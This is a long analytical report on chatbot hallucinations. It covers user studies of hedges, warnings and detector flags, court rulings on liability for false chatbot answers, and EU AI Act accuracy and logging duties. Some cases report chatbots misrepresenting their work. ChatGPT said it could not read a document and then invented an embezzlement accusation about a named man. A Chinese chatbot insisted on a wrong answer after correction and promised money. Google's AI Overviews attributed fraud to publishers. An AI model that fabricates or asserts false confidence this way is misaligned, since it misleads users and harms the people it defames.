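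The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When a chatbot cites the wrong page, people have less chance of finding the error, but the citation may still make the answer look credible. In the screenshot experiment, source icons that nobody could open received some of the highest trust ratings.

People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). For example, one of Theta's explanations stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Only three explanations contained such contradictions, so the result may depend heavily on those questions.

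Highlighting and implied answers made people more self-reliant on the LSAT questions. People also tended to follow good advice less often, though this drop was not statistically significant. In the jar task, implied answers clearly reduced reliance on both good and bad advice. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, the share following good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share following bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. People who already had an estimate may have decided that working out the model's number was not worth the effort.

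The highlighting marked words that GPT-4o had given a low probability. A word can have a low probability because the model had several good ways to phrase something, so highlighted words do not necessarily state a doubtful fact. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. A bank that highlights doubtful spans would do better with a detector that checks them against a source, although false alarms would still discourage people from using correct answers.

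### Hedged answers and the chance to check

A chatbot can also express doubt in its own words. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could search the web, and most also had answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but".

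| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

For the group without AI, "agreed" means that people happened to reach the same answer. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The changes from impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance.

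Half of the AI's answers were right, so accuracy would not have changed if agreement with right and wrong answers had fallen equally. An exploratory analysis attributed the improvement to less reliance on wrong answers. The hedges were placed at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong, but they probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people used their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others, and a search could reveal the right answer. People in the screenshot experiment couldn't check answers this way, which may be why its labels affected right and wrong answers alike.

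Hedging also had a drawback for the company, because people in the first-person group were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). They did no better than people without any AI, but the system in the study was right only half the time, and a real assistant would normally be right far more often.

The wording of a confidence label affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many phrases on trivia questions, where people could rely on the model's answer or look it up themselves. They relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% of those beginning "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages come in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences between phrases are therefore unreliable, but the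 difference between 4% and 92% is clear. A model that expresses certainty when it is guessing will lead most people to accept its answers without looking them up.

### General warnings

The easiest safeguard to add is the same warning under every answer. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. Two of the trials behind this conclusion need a closer look.

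Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After the students chose one, they saw advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other. 15.9% changed their diagnosis with a prominent warning, compared with 15.3% without one.

This trial can't settle whether warnings reduce overreliance. The researchers made every case ambiguous, so changing the diagnosis was not clearly a mistake. Students in both groups also paid little attention to the advice, so there was hardly any reliance for a warning to reduce. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the data are consistent with a warning either halving or doubling the odds of following the advice.

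In the second trial, by Bo and colleagues, the disclaimer was the only one of the three interventions that significantly improved appropriate reliance on the LSAT task. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice, so a ratio of 1 would mean that people followed both equally often. With the disclaimer, the ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The review by Blanchard and colleagues leaves out this favourable result and reports only that the interventions generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

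However, the favourable result (p = 0.04) could easily have arisen by chance, because the paper compares this ratio with the control group 12 times, across three interventions, two tasks and several definitions of reliance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the jar task. It may work for readers who can check the reasoning on the page, as with a logic question, but one experiment is weak evidence for that.

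Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not reliably help people reject a particular mistake. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Errors can mislead trained users too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free suggestions.

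More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which describing where an AI system tends to fail improved error detection in three domains. If the bank's logs show that its assistant often leaves out transfer fees, the bank could warn customers about this and link to the relevant line of the schedule.

Companies can also put a warning where few people will remember it. The university chatbot studied in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) showed its hallucination notice only on the login page.

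### Answers without a flag

If a company flags some answers, users may assume that it has checked and approved the rest. At the middle setting, the bank's unflagged answers would include the 800 bad ones that its detector misses each month.

The closest evidence for this effect comes from research on image labels. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels on AI-generated images made people more likely to believe false claims accompanied by unlabelled images. People may have trusted the platform to label everything false, or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI images and away from ordinary misinformation. The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims that came with AI-generated images. An earlier study of labels on headlines, by Altay and Gilardi, found no increase in belief in unlabelled false claims, so the effect may not carry over to text.

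The hedging experiment gives mixed evidence on whether hedging some chatbot answers makes people trust the unhedged ones more. People who sometimes saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw hedges. The figure was 79.5% for people who sometimes saw first-person hedges. The paper does not test these differences, and neither hedging group reported more confidence in unhedged answers than the group that saw no hedges. One participant did report treating confidence as a sign of accuracy: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

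Even if impersonal hedges do increase agreement with unhedged answers, the flags could still do more good than harm. Compared with the group that saw no hedges, agreement was 10 percentage points lower for hedged answers and 3.8 points higher for unhedged ones. If the bank's customers responded the same way to its 2,000 bad answers, they would follow about 120 fewer of the 1,200 flagged answers and about 30 more of the 800 unflagged ones. The balance gets worse as recall falls. If the detector caught only a quarter of the bad answers, the same changes would prevent 50 errors and add 57.

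A company can reduce the risk by not putting a "verified" mark on everything that passes the detector. It should also distinguish answers that passed from unchecked answers, as HaluGate does with its "unverified factual response" label.

### Repeated false alarms

The opposite risk is that people learn to ignore flags because most of them are wrong. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and suggest, without testing it, that a permanent disclaimer may lose its effect over time. The experiments in this section showed each person between one and eight answers in a single session, too few for a habit to form.

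The false alarm rates make the concern plausible. At the middle setting, about 80% of the bank's flags are false alarms. If a customer checks the first five flagged answers, the chance that all five are correct is 0.8^5, or about one in three. At the strict setting, where 45% of flags are right, the chance is only 5%. But the strict setting also misses more bad answers, so reducing one risk increases the other.

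False alarms waste time even if people keep responding to them. In the impersonal hedge group, participants spent 2.23 minutes on questions with a hedged answer and 1.84 minutes on the rest. If each of the bank's 4,900 false alarms delayed a customer by the same amount, customers would lose about 32 hours a month.

A single false alarm may do little damage to trust. When Warren and colleagues asked interviewees to imagine mistaken ratings, most found a low rating on a correct answer confusing but acceptable, whereas they saw a high rating on a wrong answer as a serious failure. But the study asked only eight people to imagine one mistake, and repeated false alarms may be less acceptable to a customer who has checked the fee schedule ten times and found nothing wrong.

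### Trust after a hallucination, and evidence from live products

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT and similar systems. About two thirds of the users had noticed hallucinations themselves. 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

Many participants in the study by Ryser and colleagues adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One trusted the information fully "If it's ok to be wrong" but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. The researchers interpret such answers as calibrated trust. The answers show that people vary their trust, but the study did not compare that trust with how often the chatbot was right. Someone whose trust stayed the same may have been suitably cautious from the start or may still trust the system too much.

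The survey itself changed some of the answers by showing participants an example of a hallucination, a problem some of them had not known about. After seeing it, one wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The 31% therefore includes people who lost trust because of the questionnaire, not their own experience.

People's accounts of how often they verify answers vary just as much. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always did, compared with 1.4% in the American survey by Warren and colleagues. The samples and questions differed, and Ryser and colleagues recruited partly through their university and LinkedIn. They also found that some people who claimed to verify everything accepted the chatbot's summaries uncritically, so neither figure is a good substitute for observing what people do.

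Such data from live products are scarce. Blanchard and colleagues say that field studies are rare for chatbots that organisations provide to the public, students or staff. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* is useful because it concerns a chatbot in real use, but it compares how people perceive that chatbot and ChatGPT rather than recording whether they acted on false answers. The review also includes a field experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, but the researchers set the tasks.

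Companies could collect better evidence themselves. The bank could show a warning with a link to the fee schedule on a random half of its flagged answers, but not on the rest. It could then use its logs to see whether customers opened the schedule, asked again, called a branch or went ahead with the transaction. Employees would have to read the flagged answers to find out which were bad. If each half contained about 600 bad answers after a month, and 70% of customers acted on them without the warning but 60% did with it, the difference would be clearly larger than expected by chance. The bank should count the same actions for the good answers it flagged, because if the warning stops customers from acting on those as well, it has reduced their use of the assistant without helping them tell good answers from bad ones.

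## Court rulings on false chatbot answers in Canada, Germany, China and the United States

A customer who loses money because of a wrong chatbot answer may sue the company, as may a person or business that the answer defames. Courts in Canada, the United States, China and Germany ruled on such claims between 2024 and 2026, using two approaches. Under a fault standard, the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under direct liability, the court treats the chatbot's statement as the company's own and can forbid it no matter how careful the company was.

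Part of the difference comes from the remedies sought. The Canadian, American and Chinese claimants sued for money, while the German ones asked courts to prohibit false statements. German law generally requires intent or negligence for damages, so a German customer claiming a lost refund would probably still have to argue over whether the company had taken enough care.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

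On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto that day and a return flight five days later, then applied for the reduced fare. The airline refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

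In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated a claim over a false chatbot answer as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

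Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page, because customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more reliable than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. (The tribunal made two $10 slips in its sums, and its own figures give damages of $670.88.)

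The tribunal applied a negligence test and found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", although the decision also says that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, which sounds like strict liability. Air Canada made the negligence finding easy by offering no evidence of care and not even explaining what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

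### ChatGPT and the radio host

In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then supplied a link, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents on the internet. After several more attempts, it produced a summary anyway, in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl confirmed within an hour and a half that the lawsuit contained no such accusation, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

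A Georgia court dismissed the claim in May 2025 on three separate grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him it could not read the document, OpenAI had warned him about errors, and he admitted that he did not believe the accusation.
- Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and did not rebut an OpenAI expert who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.
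- Walters had suffered no harm, as he conceded himself.

Walters also argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was negligent in itself. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error regardless of the care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. As a public figure, Walters also had to meet the harder test of actual malice, which requires clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably false.

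Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, cautions that this is one trial court's decision on unusual facts. The ruling does not settle what happens when the reader believes the output, when the victim has already complained to the company, or when the victim can prove a loss. The last question arises in a case that Lambert lists as pending in October 2025. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says that customers left after a Google AI system falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

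### The Hangzhou court and the promise of 100,000 yuan

In 2025, a Chinese user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed his claim, and the judgment is final because neither side appealed. The fullest English account is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. It relies on the court's notice of 29 December 2025 because the court had not published the judgment.

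The Chinese court first found that the chatbot's promise did not bind its developer, because an AI system is not a legal person and the developer had not used it to make a promise. The Canadian tribunal also accepted that a chatbot has no separate legal existence, but it held Air Canada liable. The rulings probably differ because Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own refund rules, which a customer could reasonably assume the airline knew, while the Chinese chatbot made up a promise that its developer had never considered.

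The court then applied fault liability rather than strict product liability, reasoning that generative AI is a service without stable, testable quality standards and that strict liability would hold back innovation. (The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, counts software as a product.) Chinese rules require developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy but do not require every answer to be correct. The court considered it technically infeasible for the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to review the accuracy of everything the chatbot writes.

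The developer had met its duty of care by displaying warnings and using the accuracy measures common in the industry. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, says retrieval-augmented generation is among the safeguards that have helped Chinese providers defend such claims. The court expects more from services in health care, counselling and emotional companionship. It also stressed that the user had suffered no actual harm, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would rule if a wrong answer injured someone.

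### Munich: an AI Overview as Google's own statement

Two related publishing companies in Munich found that Google linked them to fraud. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for their online shop, and that search produced an AI Overview above the results. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, changing company names and invoices for telephone calls that had never taken place. Google's system had confused the publishers with other businesses. The first source the overview cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

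The publishers complained on 2 February 2026, but a search eight days later still produced a similar text. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I issued an interim injunction against most of the statements (LG München I, 2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

The legal question was whether Google was a direct or an indirect source of the harm. German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect source because it only helps people find other people's pages, so it has to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as a direct source because AI Overviews organise and evaluate material in their own words, and in this case they made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court considered the statements Google's own because Google chose to offer the system and controls its algorithms. Google did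 not have to be at fault for the court to grant the injunction.

Google objected that search engines cannot check the whole internet. The court answered that Google did not need to and could have compared the overview with its source pages, which it had not done even after the complaint. The court also noted that ordinary search results are enough for people to use the internet, so the reasons for protecting search engines do not extend to an optional summary.

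The court accepted that a duty to check might arise only once someone has pointed out a possible violation, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. By the time of the judgment, Google was displaying different texts, one of which warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. This did not prevent the injunction, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty clause and nobody could rule out that the algorithm would produce the old claims again.

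Google told The Decoder in June that it was reviewing the decision, which was "not yet final" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

### Hamburg, Frankfurt and Hamm

Other German courts have reached similar conclusions under different laws. In LG Hamburg (2025), the Hamburg Regional Court considered a post on the social network X by the chatbot Grok, which said that the campaign group Campact gets a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denies this. The court issued an injunction in September 2025 because the operator had adopted the statement by presenting it on its own account, even though an AI had written it. Grok describes its answers as fact-based, which in the court's view gives users extra reason to believe them.

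The same month, a group of doctors lost a lawsuit in Frankfurt over a Google AI Overview about penis enlargement. The court found that the overview was "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. The court still thought a false overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses, given Google's dominance in search.

The Hamm ruling matters most to companies that put a chatbot on their own website. Aesthetify, a German beauty clinic, is run by two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025, its chatbot said both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither holds a specialist title, and two other titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. The website had never claimed they were specialists. The clinic switched the chatbot off as soon as a consumer association complained, then added an instruction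 to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that suppresses the German word for a medical specialist. But it refused to sign an undertaking, and the association sued.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm prohibited the statements under the law against misleading advertising, in a judgment that the claimant, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published. The court held that the answers were the clinic's own conduct because the clinic had enough control over the chatbot, and it took the quick repair as proof of that control. The law firm Härting's analysis, *A chatbot gone astray*, points out that the court refused to treat the AI as a "third party" whose conduct the clinic merely had to supervise.

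The court added that the clinic would have lost even if a standard of care had applied. People considering cosmetic treatment were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, the chatbot could foreseeably invent an answer, and the clinic could easily have prevented this. The court did not decide whether the outcome would be different if a user asked leading questions designed to provoke a false answer.

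The German position rests on lower-court rulings for now, but the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) says the court did so because the attribution of a chatbot's errors is a new legal question, and lists the judgment as not final in June 2026. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, on the Oxford law faculty's blog, Vetrugno expects the Federal Court to use the Hamm appeal to revisit the question behind all these rulings.

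### What warnings were worth

In the Georgia case, warnings to users helped OpenAI on two of the three grounds, because they made it less reasonable to read the output as fact and counted as evidence of care. According to OpenAI's court filing, which Law360 carries, a notice directly below the text box stated that "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Users also saw a warning when they logged in, and they had to accept terms that made them responsible for checking anything they published.

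*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that if such warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, no similar claim can succeed, because every chatbot can carry them. The Georgia ruling doesn't go that far, since it concerned a reader who knew the subject, had seen ChatGPT invent things before and did not believe the accusation.

Under the Hangzhou court's ruling, developers must state prominently that the content comes from an AI and may be wrong, and must add a specific warning to answers to professional questions that affect people's safety or property. The defendant had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. A notice on the login page alone might not have been enough.

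German courts gave the same argument little weight. Google contended that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The Munich court replied that a company is liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research, just as a newspaper is liable for a false headline above an accurate article. It also noted that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning could still matter in another case. The court in Hamm rejected the clinic's claim that consumers expect chatbots to make mistakes. The judges thought that many people trust computer-generated answers more than human ones, and that the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted.

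The person who sees a warning is also often not the person harmed. A bank customer can read the notice before relying on a quoted fee, but the Munich publishers depended on potential customers reading it before deciding whether to buy from them. General warnings seem to change readers' behavior very little, so a court has good reason to ask whether a notice worked, but none of these courts had evidence on that.

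### Whether a detector would have changed the results

None of these courts is known to have assessed a hallucination detector or its logs, so what follows is analysis, not settled law. The table separates detectors that stop false answers from those that only record a flag.

| Ruling | Could a check against sources have found the error? | Likely result if the company had stopped the answer | Likely result if it had only logged a flag |
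|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Yes, the linked page contradicted the answer | No claim | Air Canada probably still loses |
| Walters | Only if the system still had the text of the complaint | No claim | OpenAI probably still wins, as nobody believed the output or suffered harm |
| Hangzhou | Yes, if a search had found the campus details | No claim | The developer probably still wins, as the user suffered no harm |
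| Munich | In part | No injunction against the claims it stopped | The same injunction |
| Hamm | Yes, nothing on the website supported the titles | No injunction | The same injunction |

Under a fault standard, a detector can help a company defend itself even when it misses the error in dispute. Suppose Air Canada had checked every answer against its own policy pages, using a detector that caught 60% of errors in tests. As evidence of care, it could have shown the tribunal how it chose the detector, how often it tested it and why this answer got through. The tribunal might still have found the care inadequate, because a refund rule is easy to state correctly and a wrong answer is costly for customers.

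The standard of care also rises as checking gets cheaper and more common. The Hangzhou court compared the developer's measures with those usual in the industry, and the Georgia court relied on testimony that OpenAI was ahead of its competitors. Goldman's blog notes that this favours OpenAI over smaller companies, because OpenAI largely sets the standard by which courts will judge it. Judge models can check 100,000 answers for between a few dollars and a few hundred, so a bank that buys in a chatbot and checks none of its answers could struggle to argue that checking was too expensive. The bank also could not easily argue, as the Chinese developer did, that the range of questions is endless, since its assistant answers from one fee schedule.

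Where a court treats the statement as the company's own, the company cannot avoid an injunction by showing that it took care. A detector then helps only by keeping the statement from the public, and even a very good one may fail when many people ask the same question. Suppose a search service generates a false overview 100 times in slightly different words, and the detector has a recall of 97%. If its verdicts were independent, the chance of stopping all 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. In practice the detector would probably judge similar texts alike, so it would tend to stop either nearly all of them or almost none.

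The check that the Munich court had in mind, comparing the overview with its sources, would have caught the invented link between the publishers and the other businesses. Google argued that some of the other claims, including that customers could not open content they had paid for, reflected complaints on review sites, so a detector could have passed them as grounded. The court still treated these claims as untrue, because Google had to prove them and anonymous reviews do not prove what they allege.

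If Google withheld every AI Overview that its linked sources did not support, it would also withhold many correct ones. The Decoder reports an analysis by the AI company Oumi in which 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. At those rates, 9 of every 100 overviews would be wrong and about 51 would be correct but unsupported, so at most 15% of the withheld overviews would be wrong. Google could withhold fewer correct overviews by citing better sources, or by applying the strict check only to accusations against named people and companies.

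A company's care can matter again after an injunction, because under the Hamm order only culpable breaches can lead to a fine. A company that had installed and tested a suitable filter would therefore have a better defence if its chatbot still made a banned statement. Preventing a known statement is also far easier than finding unknown errors. Aesthetify's filter blocked a single word and needed no language model, but the chatbot presumably can no longer mention the specialist titles that some of the clinic's other doctors really held.

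### Flags as evidence against the company

A log that helps show a company took care can also help show that it knew about an error. Suppose a bank's detector flags a wrong answer about fees with a score of 0.93, but the bank has set the detector only to log flags, so the answer is still sent. A customer who loses money could use the log entry to argue that the bank knew about the error. No court is known to have decided whether a score that no employee read counts as a company's knowledge.

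The detector's precision should matter to that argument. Even at the strict setting, most of the answers the bank flags are correct, so a single flag would be weak proof of actual malice under the test in *Walters*, which requires clear and convincing evidence of what the publisher knew. A flag that quotes a direct contradiction between the answer and the fee schedule would be stronger evidence than a score alone.

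Negligence is easier to prove, because the claimant only has to show that a careful company would have acted. If the detector has flagged the same answer fifty times and an employee has confirmed the error once, the bank can hardly call the fifty-first case unforeseeable. The same would apply to Air Canada after February 2023, when its employee acknowledged that the chatbot's words were misleading and promised to have it updated. Moffatt had already travelled by then, but a later customer who received the same answer would have had a much stronger case.

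The question the Munich court left open makes flags even more important. If other courts decide that a duty to check begins with notice of a possible violation, claimants may argue that a detector's flag also counts as notice. The counterargument is that a complaint identifies a victim and explains what is wrong, while thousands of mostly mistaken flags do neither. A court that treated flags like complaints would punish companies for installing detectors, and some companies might switch them off.

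Switching off hallucination detectors would also be legally risky. The Hamm court inferred control from the clinic's ability to repair its chatbot, and the Munich court inferred it from Google's control of its algorithms, so neither needed a detector to hold the company responsible. Having no records can also weaken a company's defence. When Air Canada produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, the Civil Resolution Tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline. Liang advises AI companies to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings so they can prove what they did.

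A company is in a better position if it can explain why it let a flagged answer through. The bank could record that blocking every flagged answer would withhold 4,900 good answers a month, that it therefore blocks only those about fees and contracts, and that employees review a sample of the rest. A court might disagree with that choice, but it could see from the record that the bank had considered the flags rather than ignored them.

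Checks that run after an answer is delivered carry the greatest risk of this kind, because the company has time to act on the results. Moffatt asked about the fare on 11 November and flew home on 18 November. A monitor like Datadog's could have flagged the answer within minutes, and an email the next day might have allowed Moffatt to request the reduced fare before the return flight. If Air Canada had held that flag for a week without contacting anyone, its log would have helped Moffatt's case more than its own.

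## European Union law: accuracy duties and product liability

The European Union's AI Act requires testing, accuracy, logs and human oversight for systems that it classes as "high-risk". A hallucination detector can help with all of these, although no provision of the Act mentions hallucination detection. But many chatbots are not high-risk. The bank's fee assistant mainly has to make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI, which does not correct a wrong fee. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says this duty applies from 2 August 2026.

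Companies outside the high-risk category must still comply with other laws. The German rulings on false chatbot answers are based on national law and apply to any chatbot. EU privacy law requires personal data to be accurate, and from 9 December 2026 a new directive makes software companies liable for some kinds of harm.

### When a language model system is high-risk

A stand-alone system is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses such as assessing people's creditworthiness or their right to public benefits. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or if it is itself such a product.

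The Commission explained these categories in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples.

The category includes, for example, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about whether a particular applicant qualifies for care benefits, because its answers materially influence the case handler's decision. An assistant that helps customers complete a credit application is outside the category, even if it tells them how their answers may affect the chance of approval, because it plays no part in the bank's own assessment. But if the assistant invents a condition, someone who would have got the loan may never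 apply.

Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk rules because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Commission's examples include software that summarises medical reports for a case handler or transcribes and summarises an interview with a benefits applicant. Both exemptions depend on the case handler being able to check the summary. Medical scribes do much the same task, and the audit of three scribes found verified errors in nearly a third of their notes. The exemption therefore removes the accuracy duties for a kind of software known to hallucinate and relies on reviewers, who often miss errors. Providers must still document why their systems qualify, and authorities can ask for that assessment.

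### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the start of the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems built into products to 2 August 2028. It did not change the articles on risk management, logging, oversight, accuracy and deployers' duties.

Systems sold before the high-risk rules apply get more time to comply. If a company first sells a credit assistant in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting those rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

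Replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change, while changing a detector's threshold probably would not. Adding a detector that can block or rewrite answers is harder to classify. If authorities treated it as a significant change, some companies might delay adding this useful safeguard to avoid triggering the rest of the rules.

### Testing and declaring accuracy

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, providers must identify known and foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for the risks that remain. A detector is usually such a control, so it doesn't excuse a provider from fixing a document search that keeps returning the wrong page.

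Providers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they must set the passing standard before they see the results. These thresholds limit how often the whole system may fail, and are different from the score at which a detector flags an output.

Suppose a provider wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of its system's answers contain a hallucination. The system passes if people check 299 answers and find none, because a system with a 1% error rate would produce 299 error-free answers only 5% of the time (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). But a system with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail this test nearly four times in five. With a sample of 3,000 answers, the provider can allow up to 20 errors, and a system with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 92% of the time.

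A detector can't replace the people in this test. In principle, a provider could work back from the share of answers flagged:

hallucination rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

The bank's detector flags 6.1% of answers. With a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, the estimated hallucination rate is (6.1 − 5) / (60 − 5), or 2%, which is correct. However, a check on 400 good answers can only place the false positive rate probably between 3% and 7%, and across that range the estimate falls from 5.4% to zero. The detector is much better at finding examples of errors than at measuring how common they are.

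Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life but sets no numerical threshold. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to cope with errors, and a detector that sends doubtful answers to an employee could be part of such a plan. The appropriate measure of accuracy depends on the system's purpose. A credit assistant has to assess applicants correctly, but a detector tests only whether the assistant's statements follow from the applicant's file, so an assessment could be poor even if every statement is grounded.

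The provider must declare the accuracy level in its instructions. Article 13 also requires the metrics behind it and any known circumstances that could lower it. This information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". For a detector, useful instructions would report the recall, the false positive rate, the share of bad answers in the test set, and whether performance drops on long documents. A figure like AWS's "up to 99%" would hardly be complete on its own, since the check behind it approved fewer than 15% of correct answers.

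Many providers will use a detector that someone else made. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Free open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. A provider that builds HaluGate into a credit assistant would therefore have to produce most of the test results itself, while one that pays for a commercial detector can ask the seller for them.

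Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the missing detail. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The bodies have been working on a standard for accuracy and robustness, but in July 2026 the Omnibus still described the preparation of standards as delayed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the delay helped drive the postponement. Until a finished standard defines what counts as an error, two providers can declare the accuracy of similar systems using different definitions. In the scribe audit, changing the definition multiplied the number of accepted errors by more than eight.

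### Logs, reviewers and monitoring

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must help identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and follow its everyday operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

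A detector can log its score, the words it flagged, the source passage it used, and the versions of the model and detector. It can't record the errors it misses, and a logged flag doesn't show that anybody read it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Flags can direct a reviewer to the doubtful parts of an answer, but they may also make the unflagged parts look safer than they are.

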